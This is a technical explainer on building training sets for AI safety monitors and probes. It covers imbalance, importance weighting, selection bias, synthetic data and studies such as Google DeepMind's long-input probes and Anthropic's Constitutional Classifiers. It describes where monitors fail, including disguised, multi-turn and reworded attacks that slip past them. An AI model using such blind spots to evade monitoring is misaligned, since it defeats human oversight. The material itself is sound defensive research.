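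Tyagi and Heimersheim also tried to make up for the shortage of spam by having GPT-4o mini write more of it, starting from one to ten real emails. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives worked best, raising AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the real examples would have. Averaged over all 13 probe designs, tripling was best. Increasing the positives tenfold or twentyfold generally hurt, especially when starting from very few real emails, though the sparse autoencoder probes kept improving even then. When they read the generated emails, they found some very similar to each other, so a probe could have been learning GPT-4o mini's style.

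These tasks were small and fairly easy. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only cases where the underlying model already knew the right answer, and spam is a much simpler concept than an agent hiding its intentions. They also tested on equal numbers of positives and negatives. That doesn't distort AUROC or recall at a fixed false positive rate, but a 1% false positive rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms a day in the running example. They did not test whether extra negatives help at the much lower false positive rates that such a service needs, though there is good reason to expect that they do. Suppose one harmless exchange in 1,000 is of a kind that the monitor easily mistakes for harm. A random sample of 100 harmless exchanges has a 90% chance of containing none of that kind, while a sample of 100,000 would contain about 100.

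### When nobody has labelled the data

Class weights and resampling require the developer to know which training examples are harmful. Some methods try to do without such labels. Contrast-consistent search, for example, looks for a direction in a model's activations that gives "yes" and "no" answers to the same question opposite scores, in the hope that this direction separates true answers from false ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tests what happens to such methods when nearly all the training examples belong to one class.

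On school maths problems, probes trained only on incorrect solutions did at least as well as probes trained on a balanced set, which surprised the researchers. Probes trained only on correct solutions did significantly worse.

A second task, telling malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, is closer to a monitor's job. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method got above an AUROC of 0.75. The best result, 0.87, came from a probe that Canavan and colleagues trained instead on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and applied to the activations of Llama 3.1 70B. With Llama 3.1 8B, the same approach reached only 0.67, while an unsupervised method with balanced data could reach 0.75.

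Even the 99% condition had 100 times as much harm as the running example. A developer who feeds unlabelled traffic to one of these methods should therefore expect the bad case. Canavan and colleagues suggest labelling the data roughly with a weak classifier and resampling it using those labels, but they didn't test this and warn that the classifier could introduce problems of its own.

### Several kinds of harm

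A monitor often has to detect several kinds of harm, so a single overall share of harmful examples isn't enough to describe its training set. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) faced this problem when they fine-tuned an open model to judge chatbot replies to people seeking emotional support. The judge scores each reply on six scales, including the safety of its advice and whether it keeps appropriate boundaries with the user. About 17% of the training replies failed on at least one scale, and Keeman and Keeman first tried to teach the judge about failures by including each of these replies three times.

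Of all failing replies, 92% failed on advice or boundaries, and 69% failed on nothing else. Tripling the failing replies raised the share of boundary failures in training from 17% to 36%, and of advice failures from 6% to 13%. The judge then began to fail replies indiscriminately on those two scales. In the next version, Keeman and Keeman repeated only the failures that didn't involve advice or boundaries. The table gives the judge's agreement with the target scores, measured by intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement.

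| | Before fine-tuning | All failures tripled | Only rare types repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Boundaries | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.735 |
| Overall score | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Share of failures caught | 22% | 37% | 49% |

Adjusting the scores afterwards recovered only about 16% of the lost agreement on the overall score, so the shift was not the uniform one that a base-rate correction would undo. Tripling all the harmful examples leaves p(x | y), the distribution of examples within each class, unchanged when there is only one yes-or-no label. But with six scales, tripling every failure also triples the replies that overstep boundaries but give sound advice. Those replies then make up a larger share of all replies with sound advice, which changes p(x | y) for the advice scale in a way that a constant adjustment to the scores cannot correct.

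The evidence is also weak in other ways. The target scores combine three commercial models' grades, with weights based on one psychologist's judgement. Keeman and Keeman measured agreement on a pool of 3,000 replies that included most of the training data, and the overall score fell only from 0.64 to 0.63. Still, the fall and recovery on the two common scales are large, and they fit the explanation.

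In the earlier example of a day with 90 harmful exchanges about cyberattacks and 10 about biological weapons, tripling all of them gives 270 and 30, so the rarer kind is still 10% of the harmful examples. Tripling only the biological ones gives 90 and 30 and raises their share to 25%, as the formula of Medvedev and colleagues recommended for this case. Copies carry less information than new examples would, so the benefit will be smaller than the formula implies. A monitor with one overall score will also treble the odds it assigns to an exchange being harmful if the exchange looks like a biological weapons request. That may be welcome if those requests matter more, but the correction then needs a different factor for each kind of harm, which is easiest if the monitor scores the kinds separately.

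### Damage to the probabilities

Medical researchers have studied balancing for longer, because diseases are rare and doctors need to know a patient's actual risk. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models for ten clinical tasks covering 605,842 patients, once on the original data and once after each of three methods of making the classes equal in size. The methods were random undersampling, random oversampling, and SMOTE, which creates new rare cases by interpolating between existing ones.

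None of the methods improved the ranking. AUROC changed on average by −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. The methods also made the predicted risks less accurate. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0), rose by 0.029 to 0.080. For comparison, in the task of finding undiagnosed diabetes, where 4% of people have the disease, predicting 4% for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.038.

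Other clinical work supports this. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of research on SMOTE, describes a 2024 study of 1,566 models tested on outside data. Random oversampling and undersampling generally did not raise AUROC and led to overestimated risks. The review also found that none of the 71 empirical SMOTE studies it collected had measured calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Much of the enthusiasm for balancing may therefore come from studies that couldn't have detected its main drawback.

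Studies agree less on whether the damage can be repaired. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested two tree-based methods on five public datasets. On the dataset with 70 common cases for every rare one, undersampling raised the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 0.008 to 0.395. Recalibration, which fits a curve from scores to observed frequencies on separate data, reduced the gap by up to 66% with almost no loss of ranking. The base-rate correction also repaired the damage from undersampling, but it failed for SMOTE because interpolated cases change p(x | y). Both Andersen and colleagues and the SMOTE review cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration could not fully remove the miscalibration. The findings may differ because of the resampling method and the amount of data left for recalibration.

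The rare outcomes in the study by Andersen and colleagues made up between 1.85% and 35% of cases, so balancing should distort scores far more for a monitor facing one harmful exchange in 10,000. This distortion does harm when someone reads the score as a probability, as when a doctor tells a patient that the risk is 40% when it is 4%. It matters less if the operator uses the score only to rank exchanges, because the 500 highest-scoring exchanges of the day are the same whatever scale the scores are on.

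### When to balance

Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples makes the most sense when every example costs about the same and the budget is fixed. If experts must write or review every example, 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless examples will usually produce a better monitor than 200 harmful and 1,800 harmless ones. Balancing also helps with learning methods that would otherwise ignore the rare class, such as the heavily pruned trees that Elkan described, and with software that doesn't allow the developer to move the threshold.

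Developers of monitors are rarely in that position, because ordinary harmless exchanges cost almost nothing to collect. It makes little sense to discard them to match a few dozen harmful examples. The developer can keep as many as the available compute allows, and use class weights if the monitor needs them to learn the rare class. The extra harmless examples matter most when there are very few harmful ones, or when the false positive rate has to be very low.

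Using many more harmless examples also makes labelling mistakes a greater risk. A random sample of 100,000 unreviewed exchanges would contain about ten harmful ones wrongly labelled harmless. These hardly matter if the training set has 5,000 known harmful examples, but they matter a great deal if it has only ten. An existing monitor can help reviewers find them by narrowing the search to the highest-scoring exchanges in the sample. Heavy class weights also increase the effect of harmless exchanges wrongly labelled harmful. If 100 harmful and 100,000 harmless examples have equal total weight, one such mistake counts as much as 1,000 correctly labelled harmless exchanges.

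King and Zeng suggest collecting data in stages, starting with all the rare cases and an equal number of common ones, then adding common cases until the estimates are precise enough. A monitor's developer can do the same, stopping when more harmless examples no longer improve recall on the development set. The developer should compare recall at the false positive rate the service can tolerate, because AUROC changes little when the monitor wrongly flags a small share of harmless exchanges.

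## Choosing which inputs the training set covers

Changing the share of harmful examples doesn't change the mix of inputs within each class, which can also be wrong. A training set may contain mostly short prompts when many users send long ones, or mostly the kinds of harm that an earlier monitor could already find. The developer can give more weight to kinds of input that are scarce, but if some are missing, the developer has to collect examples of them or design a monitor that works on them without having trained on them.

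### Weighting examples to match deployment

Under covariate shift, the developer wants a low average loss on deployment traffic but has labels only for the training data. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed in 2000 to multiply the loss on each training example by its importance weight, which is how much more common the input is in deployment than in training:

w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)

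Write ℓ(x, y) for the monitor's loss on exchange x with label y. The weighted average loss over the training distribution is

Σ p_train(x) p(y | x) × [p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)] × ℓ(x, y) = Σ p_deploy(x) p(y | x) ℓ(x, y)

The two p_train(x) terms cancel, and the right-hand side is the average loss in deployment. The step works only because p(y | x) is the same in training and deployment.

Suppose a training set has 900 short inputs and 100 long ones, while deployment traffic is half short and half long. To match deployment, each short input gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each long one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. If a monitor gets 2% of short inputs and 20% of long inputs wrong, its unweighted average error on this data is 3.8%. The weighted average is 11%, which is also the monitor's error rate in deployment.

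The correction makes the estimate noisier, because half the total weight now rests on 100 examples. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Here the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 360. The weighted average is about as precise as a plain average over 360 examples drawn from deployment, assuming the loss varies about as much among short inputs as among long ones. Adding short examples would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would raise the effective sample size only to 400. Adding 100 long examples would raise it to about 655.

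A developer can also apply only part of the correction. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes standard importance weighting as unstable in small samples and discusses raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which reduces variance but leaves some of the shift uncorrected. In the example, taking the square root of each weight gives long inputs a quarter of the total weight and leaves an effective sample size of 800.

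| Power | Long inputs' share of the weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 10% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 800 |
| 1 (full weighting) | 50% | 360 |

For short and long inputs, the developer can get the weights by counting how many of each appear in training and deployment. For differences in wording or subject, a common approach is to train a second classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. The developer then estimates an input's importance weight by taking the classifier's odds that it came from deployment and adjusting them for the sizes of the two samples. This classifier doesn't need harm labels, so the developer can train it on raw traffic.

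The second classifier normally works from a numerical representation of the text. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that weights computed in a small learned representation can make the error fall faster than weights computed from the raw inputs, if the representation keeps everything relevant to the label. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) examines the case where relevant information is missing. Some may be lost when the model turns text into numbers, and some, such as who wrote the text, was never in it. Suppose the training set contains many requests from security firms testing their own clients' systems, while similar requests in deployment mostly come from anonymous users. If the texts look alike, weights based on them can't correct for this difference.

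Lin and colleagues derive an upper bound on the resulting error in the estimated loss. The bound grows with the square root of the average squared weight. In the example of short and long inputs, the average squared weight is 2.78, which also reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 360. Very uneven weights therefore make the estimate noisier and can also allow more bias from whatever the representation omits.

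### Inputs the training set lacks

The derivation divides by p_train(x), so it fails for any input that can't occur in training. Suppose all 1,000 training examples are short and half of deployment traffic is still long. Every short example then has a weight of 0.5/1, and the weighted sum covers only the short half of deployment. Changing the weights can't add information about how the monitor scores long inputs.

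The effective sample size does not reveal this gap. All the weights are equal, so the formula returns 1,000, its best possible value. To find the gap, the developer has to compare the training inputs with deployment traffic. If a second classifier can separate the two groups almost perfectly, that is a strong sign of a gap.

A training set with very few examples of an important kind is nearly as bad. If only five of 1,000 training inputs were long, each would have a weight of 100 and represent a tenth of all deployment traffic. The effective sample size would be about 20, and one wrong label among the five would distort the result badly. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing theory assumes that the weights either have an upper limit or are known exactly. A monitor's developer can rarely rely on either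 assumption.

### Weights in large neural networks

The derivation shows that weights correct the average loss of any given monitor, but not that training with them produces a better one. Weights help most when the model is too simple to fit all the data, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. The line has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. Weights help less with a large neural network, which can often fit every training example and so doesn't have to trade errors on one example against errors on another.

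Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this by training networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of test images classified as dogs. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, preserved some of the effect, while dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Leaving out some examples of one class did change the predictions.

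Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a theoretical explanation in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. For a linear model that can separate the classes, standard training gradually moves the boundary to the position farthest from the nearest examples on each side. Giving an example more weight is like adding copies of it, which doesn't change where the nearest examples are, so the boundary ends up in the same place whatever the weights. Most of the experiments weighted whole classes, but this argument also applies to weights on individual inputs.

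Later work found several ways to keep the effect of importance weights. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) blame the usual cross-entropy loss, which falls off so quickly that examples far from the boundary soon stop affecting training. With a loss that falls off more slowly, the importance weights continued to influence the final model, and test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with weighted cross-entropy.

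Stopping training early also works. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with only ten. Without re-weighting, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but took until step 183 to distinguish the rare ones. With re-weighting, it improved on both at a similar pace and had learned them by about step 70. In their mathematical model, training eventually reaches the same solution either way, so re-weighting only changes the order in which the network learns. Changing the order can be enough for a fine-tuned monitor, because fine-tuning is often short. Byrd and Lipton note that developers typically fine-tune BERT, an early language model, for three or four passes through the data, while the predictions of their most heavily weighted versions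 took over 100 passes to settle.

The closest evidence for probes comes from Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, who retrained only the last layer of a network. This is much like training a linear probe, because the layer learns one weight for each of a fixed set of features. Let δ be the number of features divided by the number of training examples. If δ is above 1, the layer can usually separate the classes and weights have little effect. Below 1, weights can work but have to be larger than the class sizes suggest. Let π be the share of the rare class and r = (1 − π)/π the ratio of common to rare examples. For a simplified model of the data, the weight on the rare class that makes the two error rates equal is

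r + (r − 1) × δ / (2π − δ)

When the rare class makes up 20% of the examples and δ, the number of features divided by the number of examples, is 0.2, the ratio r is 4 but the best weight is 7. If δ is more than twice the rare class's share, no weight makes the error rates equal. A linear probe with 4,000 features and a rare class of 10% would therefore need more than 20,000 examples for any weight to equalize them. The exact numbers depend on the simplified model, but in experiments on photographs, larger weights were also needed when there were fewer examples.

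In this setting, weighting gave lower error than discarding examples of the common class. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reviews earlier work that found the opposite for models large enough to fit all their training data. In those models, discarding common examples helped the rare group and weighting failed. A developer should therefore check whether the monitor fits its training set perfectly before relying on weights. Collecting more of the scarce inputs avoids the problem in either case.

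### How examples enter the training set

Importance weights can also undo the effects of a selection process if the developer knows how likely each exchange was to be selected. If that probability depends only on the exchange itself, then

p_train(x) = p_deploy(x) × p(selected | x) / p(selected)

so the right weight is proportional to 1 / p(selected | x). An exchange that the process picks one time in ten gets ten times the weight of one that it always picks. This works only if every kind of exchange has some chance of selection, and the common ways of finding harmful exchanges often give some kinds no chance at all.

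A developer might look for harmful exchanges by searching logs for keywords such as "malware". A harmful exchange that contains none of the keywords has a selection probability of zero, so weighting can't restore it. If the developer then takes the harmless examples from random traffic, the monitor can learn to flag the keywords themselves. The keywords are then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in deployment. Adding harmless exchanges that contain the same keywords reduces this problem, but it doesn't recover the harmful exchanges that the search missed.

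Whether a user reports an exchange depends on who they are and what they wanted. Someone whose files an agent deleted has good reason to report it, but someone who asked for help with a weapon and received it does not. Reports can therefore supply examples of agents' damaging mistakes while containing almost no deliberate misuse. The chance of a report also depends on whether the exchange was harmful, even among exchanges with similar text. Selection therefore changes p(y | x) as well as p(x), so importance weights based on the text alone are no longer correct.

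In active learning, the developer uses the current model to choose which examples people should label next, often those it is least certain about. This saves labelling effort, but the labelled set contains too many unusual cases. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) shows how to correct the resulting bias with weights, and finds that the correction isn't always worth making. The bias can hurt simple models such as linear regression but help neural networks by acting as a form of regularisation. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes this bias from the one caused by measuring a model on its own training data, which the weights don't remove.

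Choosing uncertain cases for review will probably miss harmful exchanges that the current monitor confidently scores as harmless. The next monitor needs to learn from exactly these mistakes.

To train its content moderation system, OpenAI drew a large random sample of production data and scored it with its latest model (*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, 2022). The developers labelled some examples chosen at random and others whose scores exceeded a threshold, and weighted the combined set using statistics about where the examples came from. The random selection gives low-scoring text a chance of being included, so the weights can correct for its underrepresentation. The method works best for fairly common kinds of harm.

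### Training on what an earlier monitor flagged

A training set made only of exchanges that an older monitor flagged leaves out the harmful ones it missed, and this can distort the mix of harmful examples. Suppose a day's traffic contains 100 harmful exchanges, of which 60 ask for help directly and 40 disguise the request. If the older monitor flags 54 of the direct ones and four of the disguised ones, disguised requests make up 40% of the harmful traffic but only about 7% of the harmful training examples.

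| | Direct | Disguised | Disguised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges in traffic | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Flagged by the old monitor | 54 | 4 | 7% |
| Missed | 6 | 36 | 86% |

Reviewers label all 58 flagged cases correctly, but disguised requests make up only 7% of the labelled harmful examples. Collecting traffic for longer wouldn't change that share. Ten days would give about 540 direct examples and 40 disguised ones.

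A new monitor trained on these examples can look much better than it is. If it catches 95% of direct requests and 10% of disguised ones, it catches about 89% of harmful cases like those the reviewers labelled. In deployment, it would catch 57 direct and four disguised requests out of every 100 harmful ones, a recall of 61%. If the cases it flags become the next training set, disguised requests will again be about 7% of the harmful examples.

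In principle, weights could restore the right mix. The old monitor selected 90% of direct requests and 10% of disguised ones, so the weights would be 1/0.9 and 1/0.1. The 54 direct examples would then count as 60 and the four disguised ones as 40. But the effective sample size would be only about 21. The developer would also have to know the two selection rates, which they can't work out from flagged cases alone. Random audits of unflagged traffic can help estimate them.

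The four disguised examples may also be unlike the 36 that the monitor missed. The monitor probably caught the four because their disguises were thin, and if so, giving them ten times the weight mainly trains the new monitor to catch thin disguises. The developer needs examples from a source that doesn't depend on the old monitor's score, such as an investigation of a suspicious account or a different type of monitor with different weaknesses.

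### Long inputs in the Gemini study

A January 2026 probe study by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind shows the effect of knowingly leaving a kind of input out of training. The training data for its cyberattack probes included hard negatives, which are harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| In training and test sets | Ordinary short prompts; short hard negatives; multi-turn hard negatives | Short attacks; multi-turn attacks |
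| In test set only | Long coding prompts | Long attacks; existing jailbreaks; attacks rewritten by a language model |

Even the kinds of data that appear in both sets differed. For example, the ordinary training prompts came from one Google product, while the ordinary test prompts came from another and were all coding requests. The researchers made the long prompts by combining short requests with related public code, and the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens. They removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because these were built from short attacks in the training data, so a probe could have scored well by recognising requests it was trained on.

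The baseline was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and averages the token scores accordingly. Trained only on short inputs, it missed 87.88% of the long attacks. The same design missed 1.34% when trained on long inputs as well, but training cost 22 times as much. Activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't all fit in the processors' memory, so the system had to keep moving data in and out.

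The researchers also designed probes that could handle long inputs after training only on short ones. The design they selected computes an attention-weighted average within every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest one. They found another design using AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best.

| Probe | Long inputs in training | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
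|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average over tokens | No | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | No | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe | Yes | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Selected design | No | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| AlphaEvolve design | No | 4.76% | 1.72% |

At most 436 long attacks remained for testing, so the difference between the last two miss rates is no more than eight prompts.

The simple average fails because ordinary text dilutes the signal. A 50-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes one part in 18,000 to the average. Taking the highest local score removes the dilution but gives harmless text more chances to produce a high score. If one harmless stretch in a million exceeds the threshold and the stretches are independent, a prompt with 1,000 stretches causes a false alarm about 0.1% of the time, and one with 900,000 does so about 59% of the time. Several designs in the study had this problem,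 and those that missed none of the long attacks flagged between 6.5% and 82% of the harmless long prompts.

### When design can replace coverage

The new designs worked because the researchers knew what would change and how the monitor should respond. More surrounding code doesn't make a harmful request harmless, so a probe that looks for the strongest local evidence should work at any prompt length. This also requires the activations around a request to be similar in short and long prompts, which the researchers could only confirm by testing. A developer who doesn't know how deployment traffic will differ from the training data can't build the right behaviour into the monitor this way.

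With a good design, developers can skip the most expensive step, training on the new inputs, but they still need examples of those inputs to choose and test the design. Without labelled long prompts, the researchers couldn't have told the selected design from one that flagged 82% of harmless prompts. The AlphaEvolve search also used some long inputs as feedback when choosing among about 2,500 designs, although the resulting probe wasn't trained on any. Training every candidate on long inputs, at 22 times the cost, would have made the search far more expensive. For a single final probe, the extra cost may be acceptable, and training on long inputs gave the lowest miss rate in the table.

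On public datasets with no shift between training and test data, the ordinary attention probe did about as well as the best of the special designs.

Training on long inputs did not solve the other shifts. The attention probe trained on them still missed 29% of multi-turn attacks and 36% of attacks rewritten by a language model. The new designs with the lowest overall error, which weights false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, missed 22% to 33% of the multi-turn attacks and 23% to 51% of the rewritten ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a prompted monitor, did better but still missed 14% and 21%, respectively.

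In a multi-turn attack, the harmful purpose may become clear only from several messages together, so there may be no short stretch of text that contains strong evidence. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks, so collecting more is an obvious next step. Rewritten attacks are harder to cover because users trying to evade a monitor can keep changing their wording in response to it. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of such adaptive attacks.

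## Synthetic and staged examples

Developers who can't find enough harmful exchanges in traffic can have contractors write them, generate them with a language model, or stage situations where the monitored model misbehaves. Invented examples usually change p(x | y = 1), the distribution of exchanges within the harmful class. Neither correcting the base rate nor ordinary importance weighting fixes this.

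### Why the usual corrections fail

Suppose 80% of the generated harmful requests in a training set are in full sentences and 20% are terse, while these proportions are reversed for real harmful requests. Harmless requests are split evenly between the two styles in both the training set and real use.

| | Full sentences | Terse |
|---|---|---|
| Generated harmful requests | 80% | 20% |
| Real harmful requests | 20% | 80% |
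| Harmless requests | 50% | 50% |
| Effect on the odds of harm, as learned | × 1.6 | × 0.4 |
| Correct effect | × 0.4 | × 1.6 |

The monitor learns to treat full sentences as a sign of harm, when in deployment they are a sign of the opposite. If the harmless class looks the same in both settings, the formula for converting scores to a new base rate gains a final factor:

deployment odds = training odds × [b / (1 − b)] / [t / (1 − t)] × p_deploy(x | y = 1) / p_train(x | y = 1)

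where t is the harmful share in training and b is the base rate. The final factor is 1/4 for full sentences and 4 for terse requests. The base-rate correction leaves it out, so full sentences still look more suspicious than terse ones afterwards.

Importance weights don't supply the missing factor either, because they depend only on the exchange. Harmful and harmless examples with the same wording get the same weight, so the odds for that wording don't change. A developer could give the harmful examples separate weights, 1/4 and 4 in this case, but would need a sample of real harmful requests to calculate them.

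### Recognising the writer

Suppose one language model wrote all 5,000 harmful examples in a training set, and real users wrote all 5,000 harmless ones. A monitor can score perfectly on this data by recognising the writer, without learning anything about harm. Such a monitor would also score perfectly on a test set drawn at random from the same data. In the running example, where people wrote all 100 harmful messages in a day's traffic, it would catch none of them. It would also flag harmless messages into which users had pasted text from that language model, raising about 10,000 false alarms if 1% of messages contained such text.

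Real training sets are rarely this extreme, and a monitor trained on one would probably learn some mixture of harm and style. But the writer of a text is very easy to recognise. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained simple classifiers on word frequencies in texts about financial risk. One classifier identified, with 98.7% accuracy, which of seven language models had written a passage. Another separated generated from human text with an AUROC above 0.9999. The human texts were paragraphs from company filings and the generated ones were summaries, so part of the difference may come from the task rather than the writer. A monitor can use either difference as a shortcut.

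*Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (2025) measured the effect of changing who wrote one class of texts. The task was to detect whether a text had been in a language model's training data. When humans had written both classes, five detection methods had AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.79 on Wikipedia and arXiv articles. The researchers then replaced the texts from outside the training data with text generated by GPT-Neo 2.7B, an older open model. Eight of the ten AUROCs fell below 0.5, one of them to 0.024. The methods were misclassifying generated text as training data, so the second test mostly measured their response to machine writing. These methods had not learned to rely on the source of a text from mismatched training examples, as a monitor would, but the experiment shows how much the source of one class can affect a result.

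### Removing the shortcut

Each source of training data should supply both harmful and harmless examples, so that the source doesn't predict the label. If the language model in the thought experiment also writes 5,000 harmless examples, a monitor that flags the model's style will be wrong on half of the generated text, and it will have to use the content to do better.

The harmful share doesn't have to be the same for every source. Suppose the developer has 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless generated examples, plus 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless ones from users. The odds of harm are 1 to 1 in the generated text and 1 to 99 in the users' text. A monitor that can distinguish the two sources may then give a user's message odds 99 times lower than those of a generated message with the same content. Nearly every message in deployment comes from a user, so this lowers nearly all the odds by the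 same factor and hardly affects the ranking. Setting the threshold on real exchanges corrects for the lower scores, although user messages that contain pasted generated text will still score too high.

A language model may also write differently when asked for harmful examples. For instance, it might give every harmful request an elaborate motive and every harmless one no motive. The developer can reduce such differences by pairing each harmful example with a hard negative that has the same topic, length and format, so that the monitor has to learn what determines the label. For example, the developer could pair a request for code to steal the passwords saved in someone else's browser with a request for code to back up the user's own.

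To check for remaining clues to the source of the examples, the developer can train a separate classifier to guess the source, using only harmless examples and then only harmful ones. If the classifier does no better than chance, the monitor probably can't get much help from such clues. Usually the classifier will do much better, and the developer then has to find out whether the monitor relies on the same clues, for example by comparing its false positive rates on generated and real harmless messages about the same subjects. A monitor that flags 5% of the generated messages and 0.1% of the real ones is probably relying on clues to the source.

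In Armstrong's experiment, paraphrasing generated text did not remove the signs of its source. The AUROC for separating generated from human text stayed above 0.9999 after every kind of rewriting. The classifier's accuracy at naming the original model did fall, from 98.7% to 53.1% after another model paraphrased the passages, and to 29.0% after a rewrite in the style of company filings. But when Armstrong included rewritten passages in the training data, a classifier named the original model with at least 99.3% accuracy on those kinds of rewriting. The developer should therefore train the source classifier on the examples in their final form, after any paraphrasing.

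The source classifier is less useful for deciding which individual examples to keep. Armstrong repeatedly trained a language model on half of its own output, choosing the half either by how uncertain a source classifier was or by how predictable the text was to another model. Fewer than half of the chosen texts were the same under both rules, but the resulting models got worse at similar rates. With only five runs per rule, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

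### Anthropic's training data for Constitutional Classifiers

The training pipeline for Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers uses these ideas. It starts with written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful rules cover acquiring, producing and weaponising highly restricted chemicals, and the harmless rules fall into three groups.

| Harmless rules | Examples |
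|---|---|
| Harmless chemistry | School experiments, cleaning products, cooking |
| Harmful requests outside chemistry | Fake identity documents, Ponzi schemes |
| Harmless requests outside chemistry | Gardening advice, making a sandwich |

The middle group counts as harmless because this classifier is supposed to detect only chemical weapons. Several rules in the last group put words from the harmful rules in innocent settings, such as purifying natural gas, scaling up agricultural production and ordering a product on Amazon. Examples based on these rules make the classifier less likely to treat words like "purify" as signs of harm.

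A language model trained to answer without refusing then generated queries for each rule. It wrote both harmful and harmless answers to every query, so the classifier couldn't infer an answer's label from the query alone. Another language model removed accidental refusals. Any left among the harmful answers would teach the classifier that refusing is harmful.

Anthropic then augmented the examples, changing their form while keeping their meaning and labels. It translated and paraphrased them, varied the instructions around them and applied known ways of disguising a request, sometimes several at once. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, using more kinds of augmentation generally improved detection at a fixed false positive rate, as did using more training data.

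Finally, Anthropic added a pool of harmless queries and answers from external contractors, not from production traffic. If these had been the only harmless examples, a classifier could have used an example's source to predict its label. The harmless rules reduced this problem because the language model used them to write harmless examples too.

Anthropic tested the value of the harmless rules by training classifiers with and without the data those rules generated, keeping the contractor pool in both cases. Including the data improved robustness by over 40%. Leaving out any one of the three groups of rules also made the classifiers worse, especially the classifier that reads answers. Anthropic says the harmless examples help the classifier draw the boundary between the classes. The source shortcut may also explain part of the gain, because nearly all the generated queries would be harmful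 without these rules, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Hard negatives can also make labels noisy if they are too close to what the rules count as harmful. For this reason, Anthropic left another set of generated examples, which came from an automated search for weaknesses, out of the training data for its chemical-weapons classifiers. Before using a hard negative, a developer should check that it is harmless under the written rules.

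With the finished classifiers, the system refused over 95% of 5,681 held-out attempts to obtain forbidden chemical information, compared with 14% without them. Anthropic left the rewording methods used in these attempts out of the augmentation, which makes this a fairly strict test of new wording. It is an easier test of new content, because every attempt concerned one of ten questions covered by the same written rules. The test was also stricter for the classifier that reads queries than for the one that reads answers, because a reworded query can still lead to an ordinary answer. Anthropic also suspected that some rewordings led to poor answers that were easier to detect.

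An automated process produced most of the held-out attempts, so they are weaker evidence about harmful text written by people. Better evidence comes from an earlier version, trained on a broader set of rules, which Anthropic invited outsiders to test. A sample of the testers' prompts succeeded about 14% of the time without classifiers and 0.5% with them. But that version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which makes a low success rate much easier to achieve. A later version did better on the same prompts while wrongly refusing about 1.74% of traffic, though the testers had written those prompts to get past the earlier version. Synthetic training data therefore seems to have transferred to text written by people, at least for this kind of harm.

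### When synthetic training is guaranteed to work

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) studied transfer from synthetic to real data mathematically in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*. They assumed that the two differ only by covariate shift, so their results depend on whether the synthetic data covers the real inputs.

Synthetic data covers real data well if no kind of real input is vastly more common in real data than in synthetic data, so that p_real(x) / p_synthetic(x) has an upper limit. In that case, the model's error on real data approaches the best achievable level at the same rate as with real training data, apart from a constant factor. This guarantee doesn't hold for real inputs that can't appear in the synthetic data. A flexible model can label all the synthetic data correctly and all the uncovered real data wrongly, and no amount of testing on synthetic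 data will reveal the errors.

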